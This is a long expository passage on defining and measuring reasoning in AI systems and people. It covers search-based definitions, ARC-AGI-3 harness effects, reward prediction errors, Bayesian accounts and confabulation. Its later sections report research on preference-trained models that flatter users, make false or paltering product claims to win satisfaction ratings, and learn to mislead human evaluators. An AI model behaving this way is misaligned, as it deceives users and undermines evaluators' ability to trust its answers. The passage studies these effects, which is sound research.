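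### Searching for as long as the problem requires

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) instead define reasoning by its procedure, as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts connecting the concepts in a question to those in an answer. They find the idea in John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to bring in others to discover whether the two agree.

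In the formal version, the system starts from an input *x* and passes through a series of states:

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁)

The system stops at the first state that meets a stopping condition. Both its choice of the next step and the point at which it stops must depend on earlier results, so having several steps is not enough.

A number game shows the difference. The player halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops when she reaches 1. Starting from 8, she gets 4, 2, 1, which takes three steps. Starting from 9, she gets 28, 14, 7, 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on, and reaches 1 after 19 steps. She can't choose between halving and tripling until she has the result of the previous step, and nothing obvious about 9 indicates that it will take so much longer than 8.

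A language model calculates the probabilities for one token in a single pass through its layers. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but the number of layers is the same for easy and hard problems. Suppose, for simplicity, that each layer can carry out one step of the game. A network with twelve layers could then take 8 down to 1, but would run out of layers before getting from 9 to 1. Adding layers would only move the limit to harder problems.

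Nwadike and colleagues take the general result from the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. It places a single pass in the class of computations that circuits of constant depth can perform, and searches whose depth grows with the problem are thought to lie outside that class. (The word "thought" is needed, because nobody has proved that such circuits can't solve every problem that ordinary programs solve quickly.)

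A model can get round the limit by writing down intermediate steps. It writes 28, the program adds this to the text, and the next pass starts from 28 instead of 9. Each pass now has to do only one step, and there can be as many passes as the problem needs. According to Nwadike and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, in an idealised setting, a model allowed a given number of written steps can simulate any computation of that many steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An experimenter who always allows exactly three or five steps removes this advantage.

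Some models loop internally instead of writing out intermediate steps. Nwadike and colleagues argue that these face a similar limit in practice, because efficient training on parallel hardware requires a cap on the work done for each token. Writing out steps is also limited, because a model can process only so many tokens at once. No physical system, including a person, can search without limit, so for real systems the distinction is one of degree.

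Nwadike and colleagues separate reasoning from two other ways to get an answer right. Memorisation is near-exact retrieval of stored text. "Comprehension", in their rather unusual sense, is the use of learned associations that still work when the wording changes. In one of their examples, the question is where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the association between "people" and "populated" is enough to find the correct option, "populated areas". Different systems can need different procedures to answer the same question. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to search for the answer to a fourth, but after 10,000 similar problems it may complete a familiar pattern instead.

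The definition gives a yes or a no, so the numbers have to come from tests of the written steps. Nwadike and colleagues propose two:

- Validity is whether each step is correct and consistent with the others. In the number game, a program can check every line and report the share that follow the rule.
- Faithfulness is whether the answer depends on the steps. An experimenter could change 34 to 36 in the sequence above and see whether the model continues with 18.

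If the model continues with 17 after the change, it may have retrieved the sequence from memory, or it may have recalculated three times 11 plus 1 as 34 and corrected the error. A faithfulness score therefore needs many changes of different kinds.

A chess engine reasons on this definition, because its next step and its stopping point both depend on what it has found. A typical engine tries a move, looks at the replies, drops lines that turn out badly and looks further into positions where captures are still possible. It also satisfies the definition used in this report, since the loss of a rook at the end of a line supports the conclusion that the move at the start of the line is bad. People who object usually have something else in mind, such as breadth or consciousness. The neutrality requirement means accepting that the engine reasons about chess, even though it can do nothing else.

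The formal definition also includes cases that are much harder to accept as reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues give web search and looking for a file as examples. Block's machine, which retrieves a prepared reply to anything a questioner might say, is a clear case of not reasoning, but it also meets the definition if its list is in alphabetical order. It could check the middle of the list, then the middle of the half that contains the question, and so on until it finds a match. Each comparison depends on the one before, and even a list of 10⁸⁰ entries would take at most 266 comparisons.

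The definition used here addresses this by requiring intermediate results "each of which supports the next", so they must bear on the answer itself and not only on where it is stored. This requirement sorts the cases correctly but makes the measure harder to apply, because deciding whether one result supports the next means judging their content. A program can do that in arithmetic or formal logic. In an argument about politics or medicine, a human judge or another model has to do it, and Nwadike and colleagues treat such judgements as weaker evidence.

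Human reasoning is also hard to measure because most of its steps are silent. Nwadike and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose inability to speak did not impair his reasoning, to show that reasoning is separate from access to it. Experimenters can ask people to think aloud or write down their working, then score the result for validity as they would a model's. Faithfulness is much harder to test, because nobody can replace one of a person's intermediate thoughts without that person noticing.

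### More answers than a table could hold

Perhaps a behavioural test could exclude Block's machine if we also took its size into account. The computer scientists Stuart Shieber and Scott Aaronson replied to Block that the machine's table would have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation (Shieber, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, 2007; Aaronson, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, 2011).

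A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding one word to the length multiplies the number of strings by 10,000, and doubling the length to forty words squares it, to 10¹⁶⁰.

Most of these strings are nonsense, so a designer could leave them out. But even if only 30 words could reasonably come next at each position, the table would need 30²⁰ entries, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. At 100 bytes each, they would fill about a billion billion large hard drives. A language model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, which is enough space for 20 billion entries, or about one in 17 billion billion of those needed.

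Sampling can then replace an exhaustive check. A table that held the answers to half of all possible questions would have about a 1 in a million chance of containing the answers to 20 random ones, so good performance on a fairly short random test is strong evidence against storage. The questions have to be random because people ask some questions far more often than others, and a table of popular questions would do well in ordinary conversation while covering almost none of the full range.

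One simple measure would be the size of the lookup table needed to match a system's answers, divided by the size of the system. Experimenters could estimate it for a person or a model, and it gives memorisation a low score, as it should. A network that has learned randomly assigned labels needs more storage for every extra item, so it is not much smaller than the table, however accurate it is.

But a short program does not have to reason. Consider questions of this form, with 20 names taken from a list of 10,000:

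*Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carla. Carla is taller than David. … Who is the tallest?*

There are nearly 10⁸⁰ such questions. A one-line program that prints the first word of the text answers all of them correctly without connecting any premise to another. Because the program is so short, its ratio of answers to size is many orders of magnitude higher than that of a person or a language model.

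If the experimenter shuffles the 19 premises, the first word is the right answer only about one time in 19. A slightly better program prints the only name that never comes after "than", which is correct in any order. A person could discover this rule by reasoning, but the program only applies it. Neither program can answer "Who is the third tallest?", which does require combining premises.

A system's small size therefore shows that it has not stored every answer, but not that it avoids shallow shortcuts. Size also ranks clear cases wrongly, placing the one-line program above someone who follows the whole chain. It does not separate people from language models either, because both are far too small to contain the table. Testing whether a model relies on a shortcut requires guessing what the shortcut is and writing questions on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

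### Learning from little experience

Shortcuts of this kind depend on familiarity with a type of question. François Chollet, an AI researcher, drew the conclusion in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task says little by itself, because a developer can buy any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition has five main terms:

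- **Skill** is the level of performance that the system reaches on a task.
- **Scope** is the range of tasks over which the score is averaged.
- **Priors** are what the system already had that helps with the task before it began to learn.
- **Experience** is the information it receives while learning.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the situations in the test differ from those met in practice.

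Leaving out some weights, a task contributes this much to the score:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose three players reach the same standard at a card game, with a skill of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Two of them start with priors of 0.1. The one who needs experience of 0.2 scores 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the one who needs 0.5 scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. The third is a program whose author wrote most of the strategy into it, giving it priors of 0.9. It needs experience of only 0.1 but scores 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. A lookup table would also score low because of its high priors.

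These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Chollet defines the formula's terms using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and no general method can calculate that length. Someone who wants a score has to build a test that approximates the formula.

Chollet's definition measures intelligence, and a person can reason while scoring low on it or score high without reasoning. A mathematician who proves her tenth theorem by a method she mastered years ago reasons at every line but learns almost nothing, so the measure gives a low score to one of the clearest cases of reasoning. A child may learn to catch a ball after a few throws without working anything out. The measure is useful because new tasks make recall less likely, so a system often has to work something out to succeed.

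The current test in this tradition is ARC-AGI-3, run by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. To try to keep the priors equal, the games rely only on basic notions such as objects and space.

ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). People can solve every game, but an individual may not solve all of them efficiently. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

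ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, in two set-ups, or "harnesses". In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
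| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the benchmark launched, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

Newer models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores probably come from that harness too. Other recent models remain near the bottom. Inkling 2 Small, also from November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of static puzzles from the same foundation, but 2.55% on the games.

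These scores are evidence against the idea that language models can handle only problems they have met before. They are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because the test counts only the actions taken within a game. A model's training data may include descriptions of thousands of puzzle games, which would raise the priors in his formula. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games too, though on a far smaller scale. The score also does not count the moves a player tries out mentally before making one.

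Astra's notes are more direct evidence about procedure. It described the games in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of planned changes to the parts of a puzzle. Researchers can check such a plan as Nwadike and colleagues recommend, by comparing it with the moves that follow and by altering an entry to see whether the moves change.

For measurement, the gap between the harnesses matters most. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raises the score by 35.9 points with no change to the model's parameters. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter result is well above the best Standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widespread comparison, which also appeared in The Next Web's own coverage, of Astra's 99.9% with the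 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output to a sixth. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

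Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions. But a human player remembers what she was thinking two moves ago. To put her in GPT-5.6 Sol's position under this harness, an experimenter would have to erase her thoughts after every move and leave her a record of the moves with a few brief comments. The Provider Adapter is closer to normal human conditions in this respect, but it also gives the model summaries of its history, and the human testers had no scratch pad.

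Such a score therefore measures a model together with its memory, and anyone comparing the model with people needs to state what each was allowed to keep. If ARC Prize had published only one of the two figures, readers would have concluded either that Astra learns new games about as efficiently as people do or that it learns them much less efficiently.

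## What the brain optimises, and whether acceptance is part of it

One reply is that a brain, too, only optimises how readily others accept its output, whether or not that output is true. This claim needs evidence, because any behaviour can be described as optimising some objective. Its defenders would have to show that the brain has a signal that works like a training score, and that other people's acceptance shapes what a person says and thinks.

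### Reward prediction errors

The best-understood signal of this kind comes from dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that send dopamine to areas involved in motivation and choice. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with a machine-learning algorithm. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived. Several days later, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped well below its resting rate at the time the juice should have come.

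A neuron that simply registered juice would fire at every drop. These neurons seem to register the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward that the monkey had reason to expect. The algorithm, temporal difference learning, uses the same difference. Let *V*(*t*) be the predicted sum of all rewards from time *t* to the end of the trial. The prediction error is

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

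where *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest version of the update rule, the prediction for each moment then moves by a fraction α of its error:

new *V*(*t*) = *V*(*t*) + αδ(*t*)

Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and all predictions start at 0. On the first trial, the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the prediction for that moment rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the juice is less surprising, and the error falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. An error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 now also occurs between the light and the juice, so the light begins to predict the juice. The table continues the calculation.

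| Moment | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | After long training | After long training, no juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Between light and juice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The juice is due | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, as the burst did in the monkeys. It stays at the light because nothing earlier predicts when the light will come on. The −1 in the last column matches the drop in firing when the juice failed to arrive.

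Later work has mostly supported this account. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a multi-step task in which monkeys' dopamine neurons closely followed the calculated error. But the signal may draw on more than past pairings of cue and reward. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that dopamine neurons in rats also responded to cues that had never accompanied a reward but whose value the rats could infer from other learning. If so, inference contributes to the optimisation signal, which makes it even harder to treat inference and optimisation as alternatives.

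Brains therefore do learn from something like a score. In these experiments, however, juice raises the score, and no one else's opinion is involved.

### Predicting the next word

Research on listening offers a closer parallel with language models. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people the transcript of a 30-minute podcast through a ten-word window and asked them to guess each next word. On average, they guessed correctly 28% of the time, while always guessing "the" would have been correct 6% of the time. The most popular human guess matched the first choice of GPT-2, an early language model, for 49% of the words. People can evidently predict the next word, the task language models are trained on, when asked.

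The team also wanted to know whether the brain does this unprompted. Nine epilepsy patients simply listened to the podcast while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning, and used these numbers to estimate the electrical activity around the time the patient heard the word. The estimates were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. Goldstein and his co-authors concluded that the brain had already started to represent the word it expected.

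*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the listener hears "Sherlock Holmes". A statistical procedure given "Holmes" can guess that the previous word was "Sherlock", and so estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the brain predicted nothing.

To test this, they ran the same analysis on the fixed lists of numbers that represent the words and on the sound of the recording, neither of which can predict. Both showed the supposed sign of prediction, and showed it more strongly for predictable words, as the brain recordings had. The result held for Goldstein's own podcast, and the usual statistical corrections did not remove it. Schönmann and colleagues do not deny that the brain predicts language. Many other studies have found that reading times, and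 brain responses after a word, depend on how predictable the word was. But these are less direct signs of prediction, and some researchers think they reflect how hard it is to fit a word into its sentence.

Even firm evidence that the brain predicts the next word would not show how people reach conclusions. A listener may predict the last word of an argument without following the argument, or follow it closely and still be surprised by the wording.

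### Optimal brains and flexible models

The broader claim of the Bayesian-brain account is that people perceive and judge about as well as their information allows. The standard is Bayes' rule, which Orseau and colleagues used to compare agents with devices. The rule combines the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, with the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson used the rule in 2002 to explain why objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. They assumed a prior on which most things move slowly, and this prior has more influence at low contrast because the eyes supply weaker evidence. The same idea might explain why drivers speed up in fog.

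Resource-rational accounts, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, also consider the time and effort that thinking takes. On these accounts, people use the procedure that best balances time and effort against the expected benefit of an answer. Someone who wonders whether 37 rows of 24 seats will hold 1,200 people can round 37 up to 40 and get 960. That is 72 seats too many but still below 1,200, so an exact calculation would be wasted effort. A shortcut that looks irrational by Bayes' rule alone can be the best choice once effort is considered.

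These accounts can become too flexible. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, argued that any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality if modellers may freely choose the priors, the likelihoods and the utilities (how much each outcome is worth). *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on their article, sketches a proof.

Bowers and Davis (2012) give an example of such freedom in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. After Weiss and his colleagues published their model, other experimenters reported that fast-moving objects can seem even faster at low contrast, the opposite of what the model predicts. Two defenders of the model replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds would also fit this result. Neither this prior nor the original one had support from independent measurements of how fast things usually move.

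Bowers and Davis give an example that directly involves acceptance. Football goalkeepers would save more penalties if they waited to see where the ball was going, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued in 2009 that the goalkeepers are still optimising, because they feel worse about conceding a goal when they stood still than when they jumped, and they want to be seen to try.

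This explanation can fit either choice. Suppose a goalkeeper saves one penalty in three by waiting and one in six by jumping. Let a save be worth 1 and a goal 0, with an extra loss of *c* for conceding a goal while standing still. Waiting is then worth 1/3 − 2*c*/3 and jumping is worth 1/6, so jumping is optimal if *c* is greater than 1/4 and waiting is optimal if *c* is smaller. If we infer *c* only from what goalkeepers do, whatever they do will count as optimal. A researcher could test the explanation by checking whether goalkeepers wait more often in practice sessions that nobody watches.

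Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the critics confuse the Bayesian framework with the models people build in it. They say the framework as a whole can't be refuted, but that this is also true of the germ theory of disease. Particular models can fail. Other kinds of psychological model have as many adjustable parts, and these are often harder to see. They also say that modellers rarely aim to prove people optimal. Modellers use the optimal solution to work out what problem people are solving, as aerodynamics helps to explain a wing without describing its muscles. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, had already told Jones and Love that nobody held the extreme position they attacked. Bowers and Davis answered that in practice researchers do treat a good fit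 as evidence of optimality.

Both sides accept that independent measurement makes a difference. In 2006, for example, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as how long a man would live, given his present age. They took their priors from the real distributions of these quantities, so they could not adjust them to fit the answers. The model could therefore have failed, but it predicted people's answers well. However, a model of this kind describes the problem and its best solution, so it gives no direct evidence of the steps people take. Someone might predict lifespans well by recalling a few relatives who died in old age.

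### The approval of listeners

The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in *Verbal Behavior* (1957) that listeners shape speech much as food shapes the behaviour of a laboratory animal. A child who says "water" gets a drink, and one who says "dog" on seeing a dog gets approval. Speakers repeat what listeners reward, a process Skinner called reinforcement. This is probably the clearest early version of the claim that people optimise acceptance.

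In a 1959 review of the book, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" had lost its meaning. In the laboratory, an experimenter delivers a food pellet and can record when it arrived. Skinner also applied the word to people who talk to themselves, and to writers whose readers may not yet be born. If nobody has to deliver the reward, and it may never arrive, then "he said it because it was reinforcing" means little more than "he said it because he wanted to".

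Chomsky's objection does not rule out experiments in which the researcher decides beforehand what counts as approval. In 1955, Joel Greenspoon asked students to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. They said more plural nouns than students who heard no murmur. Don Dulany and others later linked much of this kind of effect to participants who had guessed at what the experimenter wanted. Approval changed what people said, perhaps partly because they worked out how to get it.

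Some evidence also links approval to the brain's reward signals. Vasily Klucharev and colleagues asked women in a brain scanner to rate faces for attractiveness, then told them how a group had supposedly rated the same faces (*Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, 2009). When a woman's rating differed from the group's, activity in two brain areas changed in a way that resembled a prediction error. Larger changes were associated with bigger shifts towards the group's ratings when the women rated the faces again. But attractiveness ratings have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show what happens when acceptance and accuracy conflict.

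A better test keeps the question the same and changes the audience. In 1983, Philip Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on subjects such as capital punishment, and told some of them that they would have to justify their views to another person. Those who knew that the other person was liberal or conservative shifted their stated views in that direction. Those who didn't know the other person's views gave more complex answers and considered more objections. A wish for acceptance therefore seems to encourage flattery when people know what will please their audience, and more careful thought when they don't.

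### Reasons for an audience

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave acceptance a much larger role in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They argued that the ability to reason evolved so that people could persuade others with arguments and judge the arguments others put to them. By "reasoning" they mean thinking about reasons as such, which is narrower than the definition used here. On this theory, confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes, is useful rather than a defect because it helps people find arguments for their own side.

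The theory predicts that people will produce one-sided and rather lazy arguments but judge other people's arguments more strictly. It also predicts that they will reason better in groups whose members disagree, since each member can then criticise the others.

David Moshman and Molly Geil tested group reasoning in 1998 with the selection task, a standard logic puzzle. Participants see four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. About three-quarters of groups got it right, compared with 9% of people working alone.

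In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, compared how people produce arguments with how they judge them. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down an argument for each answer. Later they judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one of these was their own. Of those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer, so they were judging the argument more accurately than when they wrote it, not just more harshly.

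The results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. In a group, one member may find the answer alone and explain it to the rest. People may also find it easier to see a mistake when they are no longer attached to the answer, whatever reasoning evolved for. In a commentary on the 2011 article, the psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that reasoning is for thinking as well as for arguing, since it lets people imagine the consequences of an action before taking it. For example, a hunter can work out where a deer will go without having anyone to persuade.

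Reasoning may still be sensitive to truth even if Mercier and Sperber are right about its origin. In their theory, listeners evaluate arguments to avoid being misled. A speaker facing such listeners has a motive to find steps that really support the conclusion.

### Explanations after the fact

People can also give reasons for their own choices that are acceptable to everyone present but not true. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the experimenters suggested it might have mattered, nearly all denied it.

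The experimenters in the stockings study inferred the influence of position from the whole group, so they could not say that any particular shopper's explanation was wrong. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one.

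Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% on the most generous count. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Some named features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The experimenters found these explanations about as detailed and confident as those for photographs they had not swapped.

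An explanation given afterwards is therefore weak evidence of how a person made a choice, and the same caution applies when a model explains its answer. But both experiments concern matters of taste, where there may have been few steps to report. Someone who has just multiplied 17 by 24 on paper would probably notice if the experimenter altered a line, and she wrote down her working as she calculated. Still, the earring remark shows that people can invent a plausible reason without realising it, even when nobody has asked them to mislead anyone.

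### Acceptance as a written objective

In language models, developers write acceptance into the training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or preference training. The model that learns to predict the raters' choices, called the reward model, gives each answer a score *r*. The usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

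P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 0.5. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368, or about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the chance. Developers fit the reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

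Suppose answer A is false and flattering, answer B is true and unwelcome, and 73% of raters prefer A. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores A one point higher. If the raters had checked the facts, B might have scored higher under the same formula, because the scores depend on what the raters know and how carefully they look.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the predictable result. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other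 signals that kept sycophancy in check.

The problem extended beyond one company. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants in its experiments rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Training on such ratings will tend to make models more sycophantic.

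### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this distinction into a number. For each of a set of statements, they record *p*, the probability the model gives to the statement being true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is

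BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the average of *p* over the statements it asserts, μ₀ is the average over those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements it asserts. The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index of 1 means the two are unrelated.

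Take five speakers who all give four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Speaker | Asserts | Denies | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Liar | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.7 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimistic seller | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Flatterer | All four | None | Undefined | Undefined |

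The liar gets the same score as the honest speaker, as Frankfurt's distinction requires, and the sign of *r* distinguishes them. The person in the last row, who says yes to everything, is a perfect example of indifference to truth, but the formula gives no result because there are no denied statements for which to calculate an average belief.

Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training them for immediate user satisfaction. The models played a shopping assistant for a customer who could see only the prices. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't cover the feature. The figures are for Llama-3-8b.

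| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. More than 80% of answers now received the highest satisfaction rating, so acceptance rose while truthfulness fell. The models' probability estimates changed much less than their claims, which suggests that the models had not simply become worse informed.

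Customers also made worse purchases after paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. An investment adviser palters if she mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the risks. In the shopping test, training nearly doubled the estimated harm from each paltering answer. The index can miss paltering entirely, because the adviser believes every statement she makes.

The size of these effects may be different in current models, which are far larger and go through several kinds of training. It is also unclear whether *p* measures the model's belief. The researchers obtained it by giving the model a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of its answer. This is a second answer under different conditions, and calling it a belief assumes that the model is less likely to give a pleasing answer to a multiple-choice question than to a customer.

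An experimenter could calculate the same index for people. She could estimate *p* by asking sellers to bet money in private on whether each product has a certain feature, then record what they tell customers. This is at least as direct as the method for models, and it could be better in one respect, because a seller who bets against her own belief would expect to lose money. But sellers may come to believe their own sales talk. A seller who has persuaded herself that every product is excellent would bet accordingly and get a low score, even if she started with no regard for the truth.

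The index measures whether claims follow beliefs, but not how the speaker reached those beliefs. Because the student who copied 100 from the answer key believes it is the right sum and says so, her score would not reveal the copying.

### How closely acceptance tracks truth

A customer can accept or reject an answer, but there are other tests. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every line follows from earlier lines by permitted rules. People can also act on an answer and see whether the action succeeds.

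| What accepts the answer | What acceptance depends on | How a false answer can pass | How a true answer can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listener | Content, wording, trust, existing opinions | It is persuasive or welcome | It is unwelcome or badly explained |
| A proof checker | Whether each line follows by the rules | An assumption is false | The proof leaves out a step |
| The outcome of an action | What happens next | Luck, or some other cause | Bad luck |

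A monkey that reaches for the lever at the right moment gets juice whatever anyone thinks of it, so its reward depends on an outcome. People face all three kinds of acceptance. An engineer may persuade a committee that a bridge is safe, but the bridge can still collapse if the engineer is wrong.

The statement that a system optimises acceptance is therefore incomplete until one adds whose acceptance, and how far it depends on the truth. That dependence can be measured. A simple score, which William Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, is

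tracking = P(accepted | true) − P(accepted | false)

Suppose a listener accepts 90% of true answers and 70% of false ones. The listener's score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If half of all the answers offered are true, then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%, of the accepted ones are true, so the listener's approval is very weak evidence that an answer is true. A proof checker might reject 40% of true answers because their proofs have gaps, but accept no false ones. Its score is 0.6, and everything it accepts is true.

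The tracking score can fall once a system starts to optimise acceptance, because the system learns which false answers people accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people had a few minutes to judge a model's answers from before and after preference training. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. A tracking score from before training would have overrated the trained model. Advertisers and politicians presumably learn from their audiences in a similar way, so the same applies to people.

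Tracking may be the most useful thing to measure in the dispute about acceptance. Researchers can calculate it for human speakers and for models using the same questions and judges, without a theory of either's goals. But it requires questions with known answers, which rules out much of what people argue about.

It still doesn't measure reasoning, because even a proof checker accepts a proof that was memorised rather than worked out.

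## Separating two kinds of thinking within people

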